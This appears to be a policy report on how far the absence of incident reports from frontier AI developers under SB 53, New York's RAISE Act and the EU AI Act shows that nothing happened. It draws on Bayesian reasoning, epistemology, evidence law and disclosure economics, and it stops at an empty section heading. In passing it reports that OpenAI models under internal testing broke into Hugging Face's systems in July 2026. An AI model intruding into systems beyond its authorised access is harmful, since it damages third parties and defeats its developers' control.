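# What an absence of incident reports from a frontier AI developer does and does not show

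## What must a frontier AI developer report, and who sees the report?

Incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when certain serious events occur. In the United States, these are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to close that gap by generating evidence about AI risks that later policy can be based on.

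Most of the time, there is no incident report to examine. SB 53 requires a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs and requires nothing when none does, so a developer that had no incidents in a year leaves the same record as one that had incidents and didn't report them. In this report, "silence" means the absence of an incident report from a developer over a stated period, as seen by a stated observer. How much anyone can learn from silence depends first on who must report, what they must report, how fast and to whom.

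### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, general in its output, and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

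Large and smaller frontier developers must both report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones face a fine under SB 53 for failing to. The maximum is $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. For a company at the bottom of the "large" bracket, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Because smaller developers face no SB 53 penalty, there is reason to interpret an absence of reports from them a little differently.

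An outsider may not know which companies must report, because SB 53 creates no register of covered developers. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check that a company is covered. In New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement covering its ownership and business addresses before it operates a frontier model in the state, and must update the statement at least every two years. The New York regulator therefore has a list of large developers and can see which have filed no incident reports.

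### What a report contains and when it is due

"Critical safety incident" is a narrow term. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois define it identically, with four categories, three of which require that someone or something has already been harmed.

When an event does qualify, the developer in California reports it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The Act lists four things that the reporting form must cover:

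- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company

New York requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The list doesn't include the cause, the safeguards in place or how long the developer took to notice. Arnold and Llerena object that such thin reports would leave most of the important questions about a serious event unanswered. But the short form also makes an absence of reports at least slightly more informative, because it takes so little effort to fill in that paperwork is a poor excuse for not filing one.

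In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to OES. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, which may be a police force or a public safety agency, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack. OES could therefore have nothing on file for days about an emergency that another public body already knows about. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it, but the Act does not require it to.

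Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) within 72 hours, but descriptions differ on when the 72 hours begin. Wiley quotes the law as counting "seventy-two hours from a determination" that an incident has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum says the period starts when the developer forms a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which would usually be sooner. Either way, the deadline depends on what the developer knows or believes, as it does in California. New York also requires disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours when danger is imminent, a rule that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls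 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes in nearly the same terms as California's.

Because the deadlines differ, two regulators can properly hold different records of the same event. If a developer both discovers and confirms an incident on March 1, 2027, its report is due to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16. For twelve days, DFS may have a report while OES has none, without anyone having broken a rule.

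New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). For later violations it is $3 million, according to Governor Hochul's office, which announced the agreement on the bill in December 2025. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", Morrison Foerster, July 2026), and the law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the Paypers article.

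A developer can also lawfully report incidents under a federal standard instead of to OES. SB 53 lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard, and does so, meets the state's reporting rules even if that standard doesn't require reports to California. OES would still have the declaration, so it would know to look elsewhere for reports. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's law has a similar provision.

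### The European Union's parallel duty

Many of the same companies also report in Europe. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. These providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Some events that fall below the American reporting thresholds can still be reportable in Europe. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Bastians and Herbosch (2026),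 in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the event was reportable under the EU Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported California's position that the same event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

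### Who can read a report

California law allows fairly wide access to incident reports within government. OES must review every report that a developer submits. OES or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after "strongly" considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's DFS has a comparable power to pass on reports.

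The public has no access to the reports. SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, the law that normally lets journalists and citizens obtain state documents. The Legislature's stated reason is that publishing the reports could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. That concern is sensible when a report describes a weakness that hasn't been fixed. But the exemption has no expiry date, so it still covers a two-year-old report about a fault that has since been repaired.

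The same exemption covers two other kinds of report. Large developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report serious dangers to the Attorney General, with protection from retaliation. So OES and the Attorney General may have information that the public cannot read about a developer that has filed no incident report.

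The public mostly learns about a developer's procedures. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Neither document has to mention any incident that has occurred.

The exception is an annual summary, which OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor from January 1, 2027. It must cover the critical safety incidents OES has reviewed since the previous summary, in anonymised and aggregated form. Khari Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters, before the law took effect, that the public would therefore not learn which AI models were involved.

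### Three silences

"The developer has reported nothing" can mean three different things, and they come apart easily.

If no one has published anything about an incident at a company, the company may have had none. It may also have filed a full and punctual report with OES and seen no reason to announce it, since SB 53 doesn't require the company or OES to notify the public. Saying nothing is also legally safer than denying an incident, because the Act forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A press release claiming a year without incidents could fall under that rule.

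Regulatory silence means that OES has received no report, which OES can observe directly and the public cannot. If one developer filed a report in March, another filed none, and neither published anything, OES could tell them apart but a journalist could not. The records exemption would also keep the journalist from finding out through a public records request. For the public, then, the absence of news about a developer is almost no evidence about whether it has filed.

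Publicity about an incident also doesn't show whether a developer reported it to the state. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. If the state was right about the threshold, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the best-known AI incident of the year, and OES could properly have no report of it.

OES sees only what developers choose or are compelled to hand over. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it accused the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" from the Attorney General's investigators, according to Derek Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). This allegation concerns answers to subpoenas, not filings with OES. Still, the Attorney General, the chief enforcer of SB 53, does not assume that OpenAI has disclosed every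 incident it knows about. Two days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting.

The last silence would be an annual summary with no incidents in it. Of the three, only this one could give the public firm information about a named company, because a total of zero would cover every developer. Any other total is much less useful. If six large developers are under the duty and the summary counts three incidents, anywhere from one to three developers may have filed, and the anonymised total would not show which ones. The total may also differ from the number of incidents developers reported, because members of the public can report incidents to OES too. OES may review those reports but does not have to, so the summary could include an incident that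 no developer reported and omit one that a member of the public did.

The annual summary will also lag behind incidents. A developer that discovers an incident on December 20, 2026 has until January 4, 2027 to report it. If it files after January 1, the incident will miss a summary produced that day and first appear in the one due in January 2028. OES must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is unclear from the Act whether OES could leave an incident out of the total on those grounds.

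As of early December 2026, no one has published a count of the reports OES has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, but it gives no total. The state's register of reports owed to the Legislature, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027, and not yet filed. The records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and a bare number is arguably not one, so OES might be free to release a figure if someone asked. Until it does, or until the first summary appears, nobody outside government can say how many reports OES received in the law's first year, or whether it received any.

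## When does silence count as evidence that nothing happened?

Silence is evidence against an incident only to the extent that an incident would have produced a report. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, gives the Eiffel Tower as an easy case. Anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. Conditions in the local prison are harder to infer from silence, because a reader's usual newspaper may never cover them. An empty OES file on a developer could resemble either case, depending on how likely an incident was to be reported.

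### The updating rule

Suppose the question is whether a particular developer had a critical safety incident in the first half of 2027. Before looking at the file, the regulator has some probability in mind that it did. This is the prior. The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the probability that the incident happened divided by the probability that it didn't, so that 50% becomes odds of 1 and 20% becomes odds of 0.25. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

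posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if an incident happened, divided by the probability of silence if none did. Let r be the reporting probability, the chance that an incident, if it happened, would have produced a report that the observer can see. If there was an incident, silence has a probability of 1 − r. If there was none, silence is certain, provided that nobody reports incidents that never took place. The ratio is therefore (1 − r) divided by 1, and the rule becomes:

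posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − r)

Silence from a developer lowers the odds that an incident happened by the fraction r, where r is the probability that the developer would have reported it. If r is 0, silence changes nothing, and if r is 1, it rules the incident out. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore, strictly speaking, false whenever r is above 0, though it is close to true when r is small.

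The assumption about false reports makes little difference unless r is very low. If a developer with no incident had a 5% chance of filing a report anyway, perhaps out of caution, the multiplier would be (1 − r)/0.95 instead of 1 − r. At r = 0.05, the multiplier would be 1, so silence would not be evidence either way.

### Detected, judged reportable, filed

The observer sees a report only if the developer detects the incident (with probability d), judges it reportable (j), and files the report where the observer can see it (f). The probability that all three happen is r = d × j × f. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, j is the chance that the developer judges an incident reportable once it has detected it. The formula therefore holds even if the steps aren't independent.

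If a developer would detect 60% of incidents, judge 40% of those reportable, and file 80% of the resulting reports where OES can see them, the probability r that an incident leads to a report OES can see is 0.19. Silence then multiplies the odds that an incident occurred by 0.81, which lowers a regulator's estimate from 50% to about 45%. If the developer's rate is 95% at each of the three steps, r is 0.86 and the same silence lowers the estimate from 50% to about 12%.

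These values are illustrative, as are the variations in the table, all of which start from a prior of 50%.

| Case | d | j | f | r | Probability of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 45% |
| Weak chain, better detection and filing | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Weak chain, better judgment only | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 35% |
| Strong chain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 12% |
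| Strong chain, as the public sees it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 48% |

Because r cannot exceed the smallest of the three links, one poor link makes silence weak evidence however good the others are. In the weak chain, repairing j alone raises r more than repairing d and f together. The last row describes an excellent developer that reports faithfully to OES but would publicise only one reported incident in ten. OES can learn a lot from that developer's silence but the public can learn almost nothing, so r must always be stated for a particular observer.

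The prior matters as much as r does. A regulator who starts at 10% instead of 50% ends at about 8% with the weak chain and under 2% with the strong one. A low posterior may therefore reflect the regulator's prior more than the absence of reports.

The chain also shows where to look if the regulator is still worried. In the weak case, the remaining 45% consists of about 22 points for an incident that the developer never detected, 20 for one that it detected but judged not reportable, and fewer than 3 for one that it judged reportable but didn't file where OES could see it. A regulator who looked only for deliberate concealment would therefore be investigating the least likely of the three. This calculation assumes that r is known and covers a single period; uncertainty about r and a run of silent periods both complicate it.

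### "I would have heard about it by now"

Goldberg's chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) takes its title from the everyday form of this reasoning. According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012), whether the reasoning is good depends on what Goldberg calls the coverage reliability of a person's community. Roughly, the people and institutions they rely on for news must be good enough at finding and passing on the relevant facts.

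Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, name five conditions that Goldberg takes to be enough, together, for a true belief of this kind to count as knowledge:

- a source on the topic exists
- the source covers the topic reliably
- enough time has passed for the source to find the fact and report it
- the source has in fact been silent
- the person is in a position to receive a report if there is one

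OES does well on most of these criteria. The law requires each covered developer to report its own critical safety incidents, and OES can check its records to see whether a developer has reported any. OES must review every report it receives, so it would not overlook one.

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so an empty file is little evidence about the past two weeks. It is also limited evidence about earlier periods, because a developer that discovers a fault a year after it occurred still has 15 days to report it. For a given incident, d therefore grows as time passes, and continued silence about an old period is somewhat stronger evidence that nothing happened than silence about a recent one.

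Reliable coverage is the condition most open to doubt. In Goldberg's newspaper examples, reporters cover other people's affairs, but under SB 53 companies report their own incidents. A legal duty to report can't make a company report an incident it failed to notice, and it has little effect when the company sincerely considers an incident too minor to report.

The public is in a worse position than OES because it also fails the last condition. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A confidential report goes to the government and no further, so newspaper readers who assume they would have heard about a developer's incident are relying on a channel that may not exist.

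Philosophers disagree about whether a fault in a source can make a belief based on it unjustified. Goldberg holds that when we believe something because another person told us, the quality of the speaker's own thinking helps determine whether our belief is justified. Gerken finds the case for this unpersuasive, because a listener who couldn't have spotted the fault may be justified and still lack knowledge. Suppose two regulators have identical empty files, but one oversees a developer with excellent monitoring and the other oversees a developer with almost none. Both correctly conclude that nothing happened, and neither can tell from the file how good the monitoring was. If the argument carries over to silence, the second regulator may have reasoned blamelessly, but on either view that regulator doesn't know that nothing happened.

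The reasoning becomes riskier when someone uses it to dismiss a direct claim. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) describes how coverage can justify dismissing surprising claims. Suppose an employee's tip has persuaded the Attorney General's office that the odds of an incident are 4 to 1. If the tip leaves r unchanged, silence from the weak-chain developer reduces those odds only to about 3.2 to 1, so "they would have told us" is a poor reason to close the matter. With the strong chain, the odds would fall to about 0.6 to 1, and that reply would deserve some weight.

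### From ancient authors to AI developers

Historians have argued from silence for much longer than regulators have, for example by inferring that an event didn't happen because an ancient author never mentions it. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out how the philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the problem into three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived and become known to historians today. The chain d × j × f is the same idea with different steps. Between noticing an event and recording it, a developer must also judge whether it meets the legal definition.

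By McGrew's figures, an author's silence reduces a 50% belief that the event happened to about 21% if all three probabilities are 0.9. If each is 0.67, which many people would call "likely", the belief falls only to about 41%. McGrew attributes some of the appeal of arguments from silence to a cognitive bias that distorts the critical estimate of how probable a mention was.

McGrew treats the product of the three probabilities as a minimum because the expected evidence might also arrive another way. A developer's own report can hardly arrive any other way, so it's reasonable to treat r as equal to the product. A complaint from a victim or a disclosure by another company would be separate evidence with its own reporting probability.

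Milstead's main example is even closer to the public's position. In the nineteenth century, Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never says that Papias mentioned them. Papias's silence is known only through Eusebius's silence, so Milstead uses six links instead of three. Even if each link has a probability of 0.95, a 50% belief falls only to about 21%, and at 0.6 each it falls only to about 49%. Someone who concludes that a developer had no incident because no journalist has mentioned a report to OES is reasoning as Cassels did. For a journalist to mention a report, the developer has to notice the incident, judge it reportable and file the report, then someone in government has to disclose it and the journalist has to publish it.

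The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead also discusses, doubted that anyone could establish such probabilities for one-off historical events and thought historians would have to keep relying on hunches. Milstead suggests trying the strongest and weakest values that a reasonable person could grant. Regulators, unlike historians studying the second century, can question the party whose silence they are interpreting. They could ask a developer how it monitors its models and who decides what to report, then use the answers to narrow the range.

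### How much evidence is enough?

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science whose probabilistic treatment Pedersen and Kallestrup recommend, requires much less for silence to count as evidence. He uses the Law of Likelihood, which needs no prior. It says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and that the larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the more strongly it does so. In one of Sober's examples, failing to find a fossil intermediate between two living species counts against common ancestry, but only slightly when fossils are so rare that nobody would expect to find the intermediate anyway.

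By this standard, each developer's silence in the worked example is evidence that nothing happened, favouring "no incident" by about 1.2 to 1 for the weak-chain developer and about 7 to 1 for the strong-chain developer. McGrew's method adds a prior to produce a probability that a regulator can act on. Goldberg's standard is the most demanding because it concerns knowledge. The weak chain plainly fails it, and the strong chain probably does too, because it would miss about one incident in seven. Two people can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether silence "shows" that there was no incident, because one uses the word to mean "supports" and the other to mean "establishes".

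Sober also discusses a fishing net that cannot hold small fish. Catching only large fish with it is no evidence about how many small ones are in the lake. A reporting threshold has a similar effect. On California's reading, the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face fell below the threshold, so for events of that kind j would be close to 0 even at a scrupulous developer. Silence can therefore be evidence against a critical safety incident while barely changing the probability of a serious event just below the threshold.

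### Missing records in court

American courts face the same problem when someone points to a gap in the records to prove that an event did not happen. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows such evidence as an exception to the ban on hearsay, which covers statements made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what they assert. *Absence Of Business Records*, a section of a legal treatise, gives the example of a stolen rental car. A witness may testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental for that time, to show that no customer had legitimately rented the car. The rule's drafters thought that the absence of something from a record that would ordinarily include it was "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence".

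"Ordinarily" corresponds to a high r. The business must have regularly kept records of that kind of matter, and neither the source of the information nor the circumstances may suggest that the record is untrustworthy. The UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, a guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, lists similar uses, such as proving that a suspected shoplifter didn't pay or that an embezzler never deposited an employer's money. Meeting these conditions makes the gap in the records admissible, but the court can still find it unconvincing.

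A shop's sales records pass the regularity test because the shop makes sales all day. If its till often failed to record them, the stock and the cash would soon stop matching. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so a developer may have no regular series of entries in which a gap would stand out. Trustworthiness is also harder to establish, because a developer writes an incident report for a government that may hold the contents against it, whereas a shop records sales for its own purposes, usually before any dispute arises.

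OES's file is a public record, so Rule 803(10) is the closer counterpart. Under the text in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012), testimony that a diligent search found no public record can prove that the record doesn't exist. It can also prove that an event didn't happen, but only if a public office regularly kept records of events of that kind. A diligent search of OES's files would be good proof that a developer had filed no report. It would be much weaker proof that the developer had no incident, because OES records only the incidents that people report to it.

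## Why would theory expect silence to give bad news away?

A developer that knows about an incident can choose whether to report it, so r depends partly on what the developer expects others to conclude if it says nothing. If they would assume the worst anyway, it gains nothing by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) showed that, under certain conditions, this reasoning pushes almost everyone to disclose. This result, known as unraveling, is the main theoretical reason for treating silence as bad news, but incident reporting doesn't meet one of its conditions.

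### How silence unravels

Suppose many sellers each offer one item, and the quality of the items is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every seller knows the quality of its own item and can prove it for free. Buyers know only the range and pay whatever they expect the quality to be.

If nobody discloses anything, buyers value each item at the average, 50. A seller whose item is worth 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it proves the item's value, and so does every other seller whose item is worth more than 50. Buyers now know that a silent seller's item is worth between 0 and 50, so they value it at 25. Sellers with items worth between 25 and 50 then have a reason to disclose, which lowers the value buyers place on a silent seller's item to 12.5, then to 6.25, and to about 0.1 by the tenth step.

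The process can't stop partway. If every seller below some quality c above 0 stayed silent, buyers would pay a silent seller c/2, and a seller just below c could nearly double its price by disclosing. The process ends only at c = 0, where no seller has a reason to change. Sellers who can follow this argument disclose at once, so the market doesn't have to go through the steps one by one. The exception is the seller at quality 0, who gets nothing either way.

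Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples, who can label a box vaguely or not label it. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Full disclosure follows even though Grossman deliberately chose conditions that favour concealment, with a seller who has no competitors and no continuing relationship with the buyer.

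Milgrom reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, about a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The salesman can always reveal everything, so any other report he makes must make the product look at least as good as the whole truth would. Buyers therefore never underestimate a product. But rational buyers who understand the salesman's motives must be right on average, so they can't overestimate one either. For example, if items worth 20 and 80 were equally common and both sold for 50 when sellers stayed silent, sellers of the 20 item would gain 30 only because sellers of the 80 item lost 30. Sellers of the 80 item would therefore reveal its value.

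Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that compel disclosure. Once lying is illegal, a disclosure law adds nothing where unraveling works, because sellers already tell buyers everything they know. A law like SB 53, which compels developers to report, is therefore useful only to the extent that unraveling fails.

### What the argument assumes

Five assumptions hold it up:

- **Claims are provable.** Anyone can weigh a diamond. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to check.
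- **Proof is free.** If disclosure costs something, sellers with little to gain from it stay silent.
- **Buyers know that the seller is informed.** Otherwise a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news.
- **Lying is impossible.** Sellers can be vague or silent, but not false. Grossman's justification is that honest sellers would guarantee their claims, so buyers would ignore any claim without a guarantee.
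- **Buyers are sceptical.** They assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said.

Milgrom points out that buyers must be able to check both the product data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know". If the data is a single number, such as the weight of a diamond, a seller who reports it has nothing left to hide. But a salesman with a hundred test results could prove that ninety of them were good and never mention the other ten. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender in this position, who can credibly disclose the outcome of each experiment but can't prove that there were no others.

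### Are real audiences sceptical enough?

Unraveling depends on buyers assuming the worst about silence. Suppose they value an item at 30 when its seller is silent, but should value it at 0. Every seller whose item is worth less than 30 then does better by staying silent. Those items are worth 15 on average, so buyers overpay by an average of 15. The sellers stay silent because they have correctly judged how lenient buyers are.

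Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found roughly this pattern in a laboratory experiment. In their game, a sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and receivers what they believed about the information they hadn't seen.

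Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs about what senders had withheld, but many of those beliefs were not sceptical enough.

The leniency appeared when receivers had no repeated feedback, which regulators seldom get. A player who is told after each round what the silent sender was hiding can learn to judge silence more harshly. A regulator that judges silence too leniently finds out only if the hidden incident comes to light, so it is least likely to learn from the incidents that are hidden best.

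Even regular feedback doesn't remove the error. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play 30 rounds each, as either senders or receivers. Each round used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The shares were reversed for balls marked D, and B and C fell in between. The sender saw the urn's colour and the letters on some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver a limited number of those balls. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the estimate was high, and receivers did better when it was accurate. Afterwards both learned the colour and saw every ball the sender had held.

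The experiment had six versions, which differed in how many balls the sender held and how many it could show. In the simplest, the sender held one ball and either showed it or didn't. Senders showed the ball 66% of the time, while theory predicted at least 78%. Receivers became more sceptical over the session in many versions, but in all six their guesses were still too high in the last 15 rounds. Feedback seems to reduce the leniency that Jin and colleagues found, but not eliminate it.

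The other versions are a warning about developers that publish a great deal. When senders held 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three, they almost stopped concealing anything, and showed at least 95% of the balls they were allowed to. They simply picked flattering ones. Receivers who saw a single A guessed 82% on average when the sender had held one ball, and 64% when it had held 50. They were right to be warier, but not wary enough. A draw of 50 balls from the yellow urn contains at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown its best ball, an A would have been almost worthless and the right guess about 50%. (Some senders were more scrupulous than that, so the best guess in practice was somewhat higher.)

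Farina and colleagues conclude that, overall, selection distorted receivers' judgments more than concealment did, mainly because it was much more common. A frontier developer's transparency report can have the same problem. Three reassuring test results are much weaker evidence of safety if the developer ran fifty tests than if it ran only those three, and a reader who is looking for silence may not think to ask how many it ran.

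Readers may also be less sceptical of silence when scepticism would lead them to an unwelcome conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) compared games in which the hidden information was a meaningless number with games in which it was the receiver's own rank on an IQ test. Over 2,000 games without feedback, receivers were significantly less sceptical when the sceptical reading was that they had ranked badly. When the sceptical reading was flattering, they were about as sceptical as they were with meaningless numbers. An official who has publicly vouched for a developer also has some reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions, though it is a guess that professional embarrassment would reduce scepticism in the same way.

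### Why incident reports reverse the setting

In Grossman's market, sellers with good news can prove it, and senders in the experiments could usually offer at least some evidence for it. With incident reports, a developer can prove bad news by describing the incident, dating it and handing over the records. The best news is that there have been no incidents, but a developer in that position has no evidence to show.

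If Grossman's sellers could prove that a box was empty but not that it was full, those with empty boxes would choose to keep quiet and those with full ones would have to. Silence would then not reveal which boxes were empty, so buyers would pay the average price for every box.

Silence can fail to reveal which developers have had incidents. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have had a serious incident, and no law requires them to report it. If all 100 are silent, an observer who knows the overall rate gives each one a 20% chance of having had an incident. The 80 developers without incidents would like to lower that figure to 0, but they have no proof to offer. The other 20 could report, but each would raise its own figure from 20% to 100%. All 100 therefore stay silent, and the observer can't tell the two groups apart. Economists call this pooling. A pool of sellers breaks up because the best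 ones leave it first, but here the developers without incidents can't leave because they can't prove their record.

In Grossman's market, silence counts against the seller, but "no news is bad news" doesn't apply to an empty OES file. Under the updating rule for incidents, silence can't raise the estimated probability that an incident occurred, leaving aside reports of incidents that never happened. When developers pool completely, r is 0 and silence leaves that probability unchanged. A suspicious regulator should therefore give silence no weight, rather than hold it against the developer.

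Outsiders learn little more from a developer's announcement that it had no incidents than from its silence, unless a false announcement has a real chance of being discovered. In Grossman's market, lying is impossible because anyone can open the box and count the apples. If lying were impossible here too, all developers without incidents would announce that they had none, and outsiders could infer that the silent ones had something to report. But "We had no incidents" is hard to check, and a developer that has hidden an incident can say it just as easily, though it risks a penalty if someone later finds out.

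Complete pooling is an extreme case, because some people disclose things against their own interest. Farina and colleagues identified a minority of senders whom they call deception-averse. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they declined to mislead the receiver and often showed their worst. They made up 9% and 17% of senders in the two versions that the paper describes most fully. If 17% of developers with an incident volunteered a report, r would be 0.17 and silence would lower a 50% estimate to about 45%. The share of developers who would report may be smaller than that. At the experiment's exchange rate, the deception-averse senders earned only about 17 to 34 cents a round less than the senders who stuck closest to the self-interested strategy, and a company could lose far more by reporting an incident.

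Unraveling can also resume once an incident is public, because the details may then be good news. A developer that can prove the damage was small will want to do so, so a refusal to discuss the damage gives people reason to assume it was large. Grossman and Milgrom's argument may therefore be a better guide to how much a developer says after someone else has exposed an incident than to whether it speaks first.

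### Proving that nothing happened

Unraveling would return in full if clean developers could prove they were clean. Suppose an independent auditor could go through a developer's complete logs and issue a certificate if they contained no incident. All 80 clean developers in the example would want one. If they all got one, readers could infer that the other 20 had incidents, even if those 20 filed no reports.

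Most of the clean developers would have to obtain certificates to produce that effect. If only half did, that would leave 40 clean developers and 20 with incidents uncertified, so the chance that any one of them had had an incident would be 33%. If 90% of the clean developers obtained certificates, that chance would be 71%. Under such a scheme, having neither a report nor a certificate would be bad news, and how bad would depend on how many other developers had been through the audit.

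A developer that chooses which logs to hand over can prove that each one is genuine and clean but, like Lou's sender, can't prove that the set is complete. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, an auditor with time to read only 1,000 logs out of a million could be shown the most favourable 1,000 if the developer picked them. The auditor would have to choose the sample, and would need a way to notice missing entries, such as consecutive numbering. Even then, the logs would contain only what the developer's systems had recorded, so an incident that nobody detected could pass the audit.

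Grossman also addresses cases where nobody can verify quality at the time of sale. Buyers can't easily check how well a car is built, but they can easily see later whether it breaks down. A seller of good cars can therefore offer a full warranty against breakdowns, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less. By analogy, a developer that couldn't prove its record was clean could promise to pay a large sum if an unreported incident ever came to light. The promise would be cheap for a developer with no unreported incidents and expensive for one that had hidden an incident. The test would still be imperfect, because a developer confident that nobody would find the incident could make the same promise.

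### What is left for the law

Without audits or promises of that kind, a legal duty to report has to separate developers that have had incidents from those that haven't. The penalty for breaking that duty works like a mandatory warranty. A developer that hides an incident risks a fine, and perhaps a scandal, if the truth comes out, while one with no incident risks nothing by staying silent. If the risk of hiding an incident is large enough, developers that have had one will report it, and an observer can tell them apart from the rest.

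In the example, suppose the duty leads 15 of the 20 developers with incidents to report them. Of the 85 developers that stay silent, 5 have had an incident, so the chance that a silent developer has had one falls from 20% to about 6%. Silence under the duty is reassuring, whereas in Grossman's market it would be a bad sign. The reassurance would be greater if all 20 reported, and there would be none if no developer did.

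A ban on false statements is enough in Grossman's market, but it can't by itself make a developer report an incident, because staying silent doesn't violate it. In California, disclosure therefore depends mostly on the separate duty to report, which will only work if a developer with an incident expects to be worse off staying silent than reporting it.

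## Why might a developer that knows of an incident stay silent?

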